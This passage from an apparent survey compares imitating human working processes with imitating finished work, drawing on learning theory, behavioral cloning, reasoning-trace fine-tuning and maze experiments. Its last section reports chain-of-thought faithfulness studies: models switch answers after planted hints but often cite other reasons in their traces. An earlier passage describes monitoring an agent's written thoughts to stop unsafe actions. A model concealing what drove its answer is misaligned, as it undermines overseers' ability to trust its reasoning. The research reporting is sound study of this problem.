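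Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, which can learn parity in a single update when given the correct partial results during training. This is partly because the design already included the operation for combining two bits, so the model only had to learn which bits to combine. The proofs that parity is hard apply only to training that follows a slightly inaccurate average over the data, and other researchers have shown that some gradient methods can learn parity from specially designed starting weights.

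Cryptography provides stronger evidence. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn certain tasks from answers alone. Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn these tasks, and any other function a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data include enough partial results.

The savings in data and computation can differ widely for weighted votes, where each new bit depends on the last $d$ bits. Joshi and colleagues prove that about $d^2$ answers contain enough information to learn such a rule, regardless of $T$. They don't know whether learning from traces takes fewer examples than the minimum needed from answers alone, so the saving in data may be modest. But a learner with traces can find the rule efficiently by linear programming, a standard method, while no efficient algorithm can find it from answers alone, again under a cryptographic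 assumption.

### Pen strokes and pictures

These theorems concern artificial rules. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters released in 2015, allows a test on real human work because it contains both the finished picture of each character and the pen movements that produced it. It covers 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people.

In the best-known test, a system sees one picture of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, who review the early results in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), built a system called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) that represents each character as a short program for drawing it. From recorded pen strokes, BPL built a library of basic strokes and estimated where strokes tend to start and how they follow one another (*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial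 Intelligence*, 2021). People made errors on at most 4.5% of the tests and BPL on 3.3%.

BPL's advantage was greatest when it had little to learn from. But later work complicates the picture. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, trained a neural network on pictures alone and a similar one on the pen's path. The table gives error rates after training on 30 alphabets and on only five:

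| System | Training data | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | Pictures and strokes | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple network from 2015 | Pictures | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | Pictures | 2.5% | 21.0% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | Strokes | 14.5% | 55.3% |

With 30 alphabets of training data, Polis and Ilin's picture network beat BPL without using any stroke data. With five, BPL was far ahead, although adding rotated copies of the characters to the training data reduced the picture network's error rate from 21% to 4.9%. The network trained on strokes did worse than the one trained on pictures in every comparison. Polis and Ilin suspect that this was because the picture network's design let it recognize a shape anywhere on the page, while the stroke network's did not.

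The strokes were therefore not enough to make learning efficient. BPL also had extensive built-in knowledge, including that characters consist of strokes and strokes consist of simpler parts. Lake and colleagues credit these assumptions for its success with few examples. Such knowledge can help even without a recording of the strokes. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) describes a program that divides each character into strokes and compares their shapes. Its error rate was 7.75% on a 20-character test.

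Character recognition tests may also understate the value of strokes, because they don't involve drawing. When BPL drew new versions of a character, human judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Lake and colleagues doubted that the picture-trained networks of the time would do as well.

### When the traces come from people

The theorems that remove the dependence on length assume a complete trace produced by one fixed rule in the learner's class. Human records meet none of these conditions. They are always partial, two programmers may fix the same error differently, and one programmer may fix it differently on different days.

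Mixing traces from different sources can remove their benefit. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) consider two experts who always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. Each expert supplies traces for a different set of questions. The learner can train one predictor for each expert, but each predictor is reliable only on the kind of question its expert worked on. If the learner can't tell which predictor to trust on a new question, then under cryptographic assumptions the task can again become impossible to learn efficiently. This is true even if every trace is correct and labeled with its source.

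The learner can still do well if it may submit both predictors' answers and gets credit when either is right. It can also avoid the problem by choosing, over several rounds, which expert to ask which questions. A small set of traces from one source can also provably be more useful than a very large unlabeled mixture. This is consistent with how companies and researchers rewrite worked solutions in a uniform style before training on them. Rewriting human working sessions this way would make them easier to learn from, but it would also remove some of the variety that a process imitator is supposed to reproduce.

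Training on traces can harm a learner that can't represent the process that produced them. Suppose a programmer often consults handwritten notes that the recording doesn't show. The learner may have rules that predict her finished programs well, but none that predict her steps. Altabaa and colleagues show an extreme case in which every rule does equally badly on the traces. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on traces then learns nothing, though it would have succeeded if trained only on the answers.

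The theorems also assume that each question has one correct answer, but a mathematical statement can have many valid proofs and a programming task many good solutions. They apply only to imitation. For systems that learn from rewards, scoring each step and scoring only the result can require nearly the same amount of data.

### Counting the cost of each example

Traces are the cheaper choice when

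$$\frac{\text{cost of one trace}}{\text{cost of one answer}} < \frac{\text{answers needed}}{\text{traces needed}}$$

In the coin-flip example, the right side is 4 for ten steps and about 402 for 1,000 steps. For the leap-year rule, it is about 36.

If data were priced by the token, answers would be cheaper than traces in the coin-flip example at either length. Four traces of 1,000 tokens each contain 4,000 tokens, compared with 1,609 for the answers. Because the number of answers needed grows at most in proportion to $T$, making traces longer never gives them a decisive price advantage.

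But an expert has to go through the steps to produce an answer anyway, so a trace adds only the time needed to record them. If solving a problem takes an hour and recording the work adds ten minutes, a trace takes about 17% longer to produce than an answer, and traces are clearly the better choice in all these examples. The comparison changes again when the answers already exist, as finished programs on the web do, because then only the traces would require new work.

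Altabaa and colleagues suggest combining many cheap answers with a few traces, and they analyze learners that use both. This seems the most realistic plan for learning from human work, because records of the process are scarce. For tasks like parity, a few traces could be worth buying even at a high price, because more answers would not have helped the transformer that learned nothing in two million steps.

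## Which kind of imitation holds up better in unfamiliar situations?

The theorems about sample complexity assume that a learner is tested on the same kinds of questions it trained on. But a system that acts over many steps creates some of its own situations, and a mistake can lead to one that no demonstration covers. Process imitation has an advantage there if the records show people recovering from mistakes and finding the information they need. Records of smooth expert work often lack both, and some of their extra detail can mislead a learner.

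### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a cloned policy learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. A small steering error puts the car near the edge of the road, where the driver never went. The policy has no example to copy there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car further from the middle. Researchers call this compounding error.

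Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad it can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance that it makes any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case, every later step also goes wrong, for a total of at most $T$ mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

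$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this bound is 100 mistakes, which rules nothing out because the task has only 100 steps. For a policy that has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and gets everything wrong afterwards, the exact figure is

$$T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon} \approx 37$$

A policy that kept its 1% error rate after a mistake would make only $\varepsilon T = 1$ mistake on average. The length of the task strongly affects the difference:

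| Steps | Mistakes if the policy never recovers | Mistakes if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the cycle. For example, if a driving policy drifts toward the edge of the road, the next round of data includes the expert's corrections for steering back.

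The guarantee for DAgger depends on how much a single mistake can cost. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare a run in which the policy acts for 50 steps before the expert takes over with one in which it acts for 49. The runs differ in one decision. The policy disagrees with the expert there with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and a disagreement adds at most $u$. It takes $T$ such changes to get from a run that the expert controls entirely to one that the policy controls entirely, so the extra cost is at most

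$$u \varepsilon T$$

In the example, the bound is 1 if $u$ is 1, and 5 if recovering from a mistake can take five steps. If a mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to $\varepsilon T^2$. $\varepsilon$ is now the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which may be higher than its error rate in the expert's situations. DAgger aims to reduce the error rate in the policy's own situations, and needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

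Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right next to obstacles, a position missing from the expert's demonstrations. DAgger's policies learned to get free because they had been stuck during training and the expert had labeled those moments with the action it would take.

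DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training and can judge situations the expert didn't create. For the calculator, the programmer would have to look at half-broken files written by a policy and say what she would do next. Neither her finished files nor a log of her own work contains those answers. GAIL trains the learner to visit each situation as often as the expert does. It doesn't need the programmer's answers, but it does need a simulator for the learner to practice in.

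### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

Foster and colleagues showed that the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound, which for more than a decade led researchers to expect cloning to do badly on long tasks, is often too pessimistic. They counted how many whole trajectories contain a disagreement with the expert, instead of how many steps do. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner and the expert go through identical situations until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is then the same whichever of them is acting, so researchers can measure it directly from the demonstrations. If that chance is 1%, the learner loses at most 1% of the total reward, even if it never recovers.

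This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a 1% error rate at each step put a mistake in 63% of all runs. The new result is that cloning with the usual log loss can make whole trajectories accurate, because adding the loss over the steps scores the probability of the entire trajectory. For a finite list $\Pi$ of possible policies, $n$ demonstrations and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

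$$\frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps does not appear. With 1,000 possible policies, about 8,500 demonstrations are enough to get within 1% of the maximum total reward with 95% confidence, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

The result requires the list of possible policies to include the expert's own. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, or that list will grow rapidly with the number of steps. Finally, the total reward must stay fixed as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a full point, the possible loss grows in proportion to the task's length, though still not to its square.

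Human demonstrators also vary in what they do, which weakens the guarantee. If the expert acts randomly, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When every step earns a reward, the number needed can also grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that asking the expert questions doesn't avoid this in general, though it can help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is random and very complicated, but a simple second move corrects any mistake in the first. DAgger only has to learn the correction, while a learner with demonstrations alone has to learn the complicated move.

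In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 500 did not make the cloned policies do worse relative to the experts. But in a text task where a model had to close open brackets in the right order, longer sequences increased the error. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the expert's behavior getting more complicated as the sequences got longer. Many long human tasks probably also get more complicated with length, as large programs do.

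### Small errors in steering and movement

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as steering angles. A learner almost never matches an angle exactly, so nearly every trajectory contains a disagreement, and the argument based on whole trajectories no longer works. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially in this setting. An error that grows by 10% at each step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

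This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a small push die away. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilize the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, so any attempt to match them makes one of the two systems unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, policies that sent no commands or random commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their errors didn't accumulate.

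For stable systems, the proof covers only simple policies, meaning those that respond smoothly to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on it. More complicated policies, or demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations, can avoid the problem. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth in error.

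*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two ways around these results that robotics researchers already used. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the situation again. In a stable system, the effects of an error fade during the chunk, before the policy can react badly to them. Predicting several actions but carrying out only the first does not give this protection.

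Their second remedy changes the demonstrations. Someone adds random noise to the expert's actions as the expert performs the task, which pushes it slightly off course and shows how it gets back. The data contain the actions the expert intended, without the noise. The learner trains on a mixture of these demonstrations and ordinary ones. The results of the three papers apply under different conditions:

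| Conditions | Training method | How the worst-case error grows with task length |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can match actions exactly; the expert is consistent and among the possible policies; parameters are shared; total reward is fixed | Cloning with log loss | Not at all |
| Continuous actions, stable system, simple policy | Any method using only ordinary demonstrations | Exponentially |
| Continuous actions, stable system, policy stable in the learner's own model of the system | Cloning with long enough chunks | Not at all |
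| Continuous actions, unstable system | Any method using only ordinary demonstrations | Exponentially |
| Continuous actions, smooth system that the expert keeps stable | Cloning with half of the demonstrations noisy | In proportion to length |

For continuous actions, the last column compares the error in use with the error on the training demonstrations.

In a simulation of a running robot called HalfCheetah, adding noise to the demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, even though the expert never saw the learner's mistakes. Chunking failed badly there because the robot is unstable without constant correction. In a tool-hanging task, where a low-level controller keeps the robot arm stable, slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. The experts in these tests were trained policies, so the results don't show how well the same approach would work with human demonstrators.

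They do suggest a way to use human records. People who make a mistake and fix it demonstrate recovery without anyone adding noise. But Zhang and colleagues found that performance collapsed when the learner copied the noisy actions instead of the intended ones. By analogy, a system trained on the programmer's session could learn to respond to the error by adding the import line, while her original omission is left out of the training loss. This would not be process imitation in the strict sense, which would copy the omission too.

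### When more information makes a policy worse

A process record can contain clues that predict what a person will do but don't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking well from the light. But when that policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives better.

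The most common clue of this kind is the person's previous action, since people often continue what they were doing. de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen in several Atari games. In Pong, policies given this information predicted the expert's moves better on demonstrations they had not trained on, but scored worse when they played. An earlier driving experiment, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce, found the same pattern. The policy with access to the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than the policy without it (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove about half as far and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the number of collisions varied widely between runs.

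Models predict the next edit to a text better when they can see earlier revisions. This doesn't show whether the same models would edit well by themselves, because people made the edits in the test. A model could get many predictions right by continuing the previous kind of edit, without learning what prompts people to start a new one.

One remedy is to work out which inputs matter. De Haan and colleagues trained a single policy that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then looked for the best subset, either by running the policy and measuring its reward or by asking the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions. The second approach needed far fewer questions than DAgger. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat the previous action, with a method that uses only recorded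 demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify misleading inputs by varying the situation in which the demonstrations start. This requires control over the starting situation but no questions to the expert.

### Copying someone who knew more

A policy can also fail because the record has too little information. In an example from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens the right box. The record shows only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

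In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. An imitator that doesn't know where the prize is will therefore open a box at random. But it has learned that opening a box leads to a prize, so it is certain it will find one and is wrong half the time. More demonstrations would not help, because its model of the demonstrations is already perfect.

The mistake is to treat the imitator's own choice as evidence. When the expert opens box 1, this reveals that the prize is there. When the imitator opens box 1, it reveals nothing. In the notation of causal inference, $do(a)$ means that something outside the usual process set the action to $a$:

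$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the imitator uses the second probability, it can learn from what it finds in the box without first treating its own guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that this correction requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert, and the records alone may not reveal them. The problem is smaller when the situation contains enough clues to what the expert knew.

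Finished text often leaves out the information its writer relied on. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos, and the chatbot agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. A model that generates the same sentence without having seen the menu may then continue as if its own sentence were good evidence of what the restaurant serves.

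A process record could help only if it shows the writer looking at the menu, which an imitator with access to the menu could then learn to do. An imitator trained on a log of keystrokes in a text editor would be no better off than one trained on the finished page, because the log would show the writer typing "cheeseburgers" but not where the information came from.

### Finished work and the model's own mistakes

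Authors usually correct their mistakes before anyone else sees the work, so finished work contains few examples of recovering from a mistake. This matters for language models because, during training, they predict each next token from text that a person wrote, a procedure called teacher forcing. When they generate text, they predict from text that includes their own words and any mistakes in them. Researchers often call this mismatch exposure bias.

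A calculation by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, shows how much the mismatch can matter. It fits a sequence of yes-or-no symbols in which one error makes all the later symbols wrong until a second error happens to reverse the first. If the model has error rate $\varepsilon$ after a correct symbol, the expected number of wrong symbols in a sequence of length $T$ is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

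A model with a 1% error rate can make about 29 mistakes on average over 100 symbols if it predicts each symbol from its own earlier predictions, but it would make only one if someone corrected each symbol before it predicted the next.

The effect was much smaller in a test on real handwriting. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. It read 82% of letters correctly without the clue, 83.6% after training with the correct previous letters, and 85.5% after training on its own guesses with DAgger. A wrong guess had a limited effect on later ones because the program could still see the picture of the next letter.

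Language models fall between these cases. They choose from a fixed set of tokens and use the same parameters at every position, so they meet two of the conditions under which Foster and colleagues found that length need not matter. But human authors vary, and no model's parameters reproduce them exactly. Some published text also contains corrections, such as a forum thread in which someone points out an error, so training on artifacts includes some examples of recovering from mistakes.

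A model that writes code from left to right has a harder time recovering from mistakes. If it leaves out an import line, few finished files show what should come next, and it can't go back and add the line unless it has a way to edit.

### Early experiments on copying the steps

Two experiments, from 2022 and 2023, directly tested whether learning the steps behind a decision helps in unfamiliar situations. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) used mazes. The expert was breadth-first search, an algorithm that spreads out from the starting point until it reaches the goal and then traces the path back. A behavioral cloning policy learned to predict the next move from a picture of the maze. A procedure cloning policy learned to predict each stage of the search and then the move.

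Behavioral cloning and procedure cloning both did well on the mazes they trained on. On ten new mazes of the larger size, behavioral cloning never reached the goal, while procedure cloning reached it every time in the best case. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues also trained a policy to predict the search as a separate task, without using that prediction to choose the move. This helped in small mazes but not in large ones, so the benefit depended on working through the steps before acting.

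Gains were smaller on other tasks. When two simulated robot arms had to sweep particles into bowls, procedure cloning got 83.9% of the particles in, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In simple video games, policies learned from an expert that searched through possible futures in a predictable version of each game. When tested on versions with randomly repeated actions or rising difficulty, procedure cloning scored higher than behavioral cloning in every game.

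These procedures were unusually well suited to copying. Breadth-first search solves any maze, so a policy that learns it should be able to solve new ones. A programmer's habits aren't guaranteed to work on new problems, and a person would have to decide how to turn them into a series of steps. Procedure cloning also needs more computation, because the policy has to generate the steps before each action.

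Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, had an agent imitate written thoughts as well as actions. The agent moved through a grid of rooms, following instructions such as to open a door or put one object next to another. A program solved a million of these tasks, and fixed rules turned its internal plans into sentences such as "open red door to explore". One part of the agent learned to write the thought $h_t$, and another learned to choose the action $a_t$ based on it. Leaving out the instructions and observations that both parts also received, the loss was

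$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[-2\log \pi(h_t \mid h_1,\dots,h_{t-1}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The agent learned faster than one trained only on actions and finished with a higher success rate. It also outperformed a version with nearly the same design that did not learn from the written thoughts, so its larger size doesn't explain the gain.

Hu and Clune then tested the agents on harder tasks. The training tasks took 84 steps on average, and the hardest tests took more than 425, a length that had less than a 0.006% chance of appearing in training. The agent that learned thoughts did better at every difficulty, and its advantage grew as the tasks got less familiar. When the solver's correct thoughts replaced the agent's own, the agent succeeded almost every time even on the hardest tasks, so its weakness in unfamiliar situations was in planning rather than in carrying out plans.

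The agent's thoughts also continued to predict its actions accurately on unfamiliar tasks. Hu and Clune used this to stop the agent whenever a thought mentioned an action they had declared unsafe, such as picking up a ball, which prevented almost all unsafe actions. This evidence comes from an agent that was designed to act on its written thoughts and had no incentive to hide its plans.

Both agents in the main comparison learned from step-by-step demonstrations, so the experiment tests whether adding thoughts to actions helps, not whether imitating a process works better than imitating finished work. The thoughts also came from a program that always had a sensible plan. People thinking aloud would be less consistent, and they might not mention what determined their choice.

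Errors also compounded in an early version of the agent, which had always trained with the solver's correct thoughts. During testing, it switched back and forth between wrong plans without trying anything new. Hu and Clune first changed abruptly to training on the agent's own thoughts, but the agent produced too much nonsense. They got good results by gradually reducing the share of correct thoughts from 100% to zero. They had also added random wrong moves to the demonstrations, so the agent saw the solver continue after mistakes, but it never trained in situations that its own wrong moves had created.

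## Does a model trained on reasoning traces follow the reasoning they show?

Hu and Clune built their agent so that each action depended partly on the thought it had just written. An ordinary language model has no separate part that makes its answer depend on its reasoning. It learns the reasoning trace and the answer as one continuous text, so it could learn to write convincing steps without using them to reach the answer. It might copy only the style of the reasoning, its structure (trying an approach, checking it and going back), or the method that makes the reasoning work.

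### Copying the style of an answer

In 2023, many developers tried to copy ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

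However, on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge with known answers, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after the training. ChatGPT scored 31%. The training had mainly changed the model's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time when asked a second time. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was wrong. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could easily miss such errors.

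Narrower imitation worked better. The same model scored 27% after training on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly trains it to use that knowledge.

### A thousand reasoning traces

ChatGPT's answers were finished products. Two years later, researchers got much better results by training on a small number of long reasoning traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 difficult questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write a trace and an answer for each. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15.

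Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave much worse results than training on 1,000 carefully selected ones, while training on the full pool of 59,000 was not substantially better. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn how to reason as well as what to answer.

Muennighoff and colleagues raised the score to 17 problems by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop, which made it think for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) disputes what this part of the work shows. It finds that scores rise with the length of the reasoning even in models without this training, mainly because cutting the reasoning short lowers scores. This finding does not affect the rise from 8 problems to 15, which Muennighoff and colleagues measured without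 adding "Wait".

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples, 817 problems selected from tens of millions. Its model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, while earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Ye and colleagues think the model had already learned the mathematics and the traces showed it how to use that knowledge, which is much like the explanation Gudibande and colleagues gave for their failures.

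Base models also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, so these results alone don't show that the traces made the difference. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, held the base model fixed. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ, a model trained to reason at length, and another on short worked solutions from an existing collection. Qwen's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 40.0% with the long traces and fell from 16.7% to 13.3% with the short solutions.

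The two kinds of data may have differed in quality as well as length. One short solution that Li and colleagues print derives two conditions that no number can satisfy together, then leaves one out and gives 100 as the answer instead of 901.

### Damaging the traces

Li and colleagues then damaged the long traces in various ways to find out which features the model needed. They trained a new copy of the model on each damaged version and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

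| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| "Wait", "but" and similar phrases removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

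(Li and colleagues give 56.7 as the average without additional training, but the four scores they list average 54.2.)

"LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations" concludes that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training on the traces, even though every step was still there. Models trained on shuffled traces learned the phrases of self-correction but not how to correct themselves, and often opened with "Alternatively" or "Wait" when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

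The results with random digits are weaker evidence that content doesn't matter. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are untouched and another 7% happen to be replaced with themselves. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learned these probabilities and wrote the most likely digit would still get its arithmetic right. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model can't learn which is right, which may be why the score collapsed to 2.7. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the model withstood the random replacements because it could still recover the correct content.

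The row with deleted steps comes closest to a direct comparison of process and product. It used the same problems and teacher model as the correct traces. The training data kept the full final solution with its explanation but left out the exploration before it, including the false starts and checks. The model trained on this data did worse than with no additional training. Part of the reason may be that it learned to write less and so did less computation on each problem. But the models trained on shuffled steps wrote at great length and gained little, so length alone can't explain the benefit of the correct traces.

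### Traces from the wrong maze

Li and colleagues started with a model that could already do mathematics, whereas *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on a task where a program could check every step. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken to reach it plus estimated distance to the goal. Each line of a trace records a cell that A* added to the list or finished exploring, along with those two numbers.

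One model trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions, and a second trained on the same mazes with correct traces before the solutions. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each maze came with a record of a search through a different one. The solutions stayed correct. The table shows how often each model found a valid path, first in new mazes of the type used for training and then in cave-like mazes of an unfamiliar type:

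| Training data | Familiar type | Unfamiliar type |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes and solutions | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant traces helped as much as the correct ones. In a second pair of models, trained on a different type of maze, they helped more. The model trained on irrelevant traces solved 89.1% of familiar mazes, while the one trained on correct traces solved 56.2%. The models trained on irrelevant traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, so they cannot have found the path by writing out the search. As with reconstructed thoughts, the extra computation may help regardless of what the tokens mean, though the experiment doesn't establish how.

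Even the models trained on correct traces did not always follow the traces they produced. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the first model's correct paths came after a valid trace. In a separate test with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, a model found a path 16.2% of the time, and barely half of those paths came after a valid trace. In one case, further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

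These findings seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose model got worse when trained on steps from other problems. But Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems within one trace, whereas each swapped maze trace was coherent from beginning to end. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that swapping a small share of the traces hurt performance, which recovered as the share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency across the training data matters more than correctness. A model can learn to ignore the maze information in the traces when every trace is irrelevant, but not when only some are, because it can't distinguish those from the relevant ones.

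It is unclear how far this applies to reasoning in ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues chose mazes because there is no agreed standard for what makes a step of English reasoning valid. They report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a model that had already learned language, but the task was still mazes. In other tasks, the content of the steps clearly matters. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) trained models to multiply large numbers and found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces made little difference. The models needed the intermediate results but not the words around them. Success in the parity experiments also depended on correct partial results.

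The difference probably depends on whether a model can work out the answer internally. If it can't, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as stored information that lets a computation continue from one token to the next, and argues that their meaning in English may be a poor guide to their role. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to calling them thoughts at all. That objection seems right for the maze models, but it needs qualifying for multiplication, because the model goes on to use the numbers in the trace.

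### Planting a hint

Researchers can't check English reasoning line by line as they can with a maze, so they change one cause of an answer and see whether it appears in the trace. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the trace mentions the hint.

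In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method with six types of hint. They found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time (recounted in *Lie to Me*, Young 2026). When they didn't acknowledge a hint, the models gave other reasons for their answers, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did for their choice of stockings.

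Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. The rate also varied by type of hint: models acknowledged a hint about illicit access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

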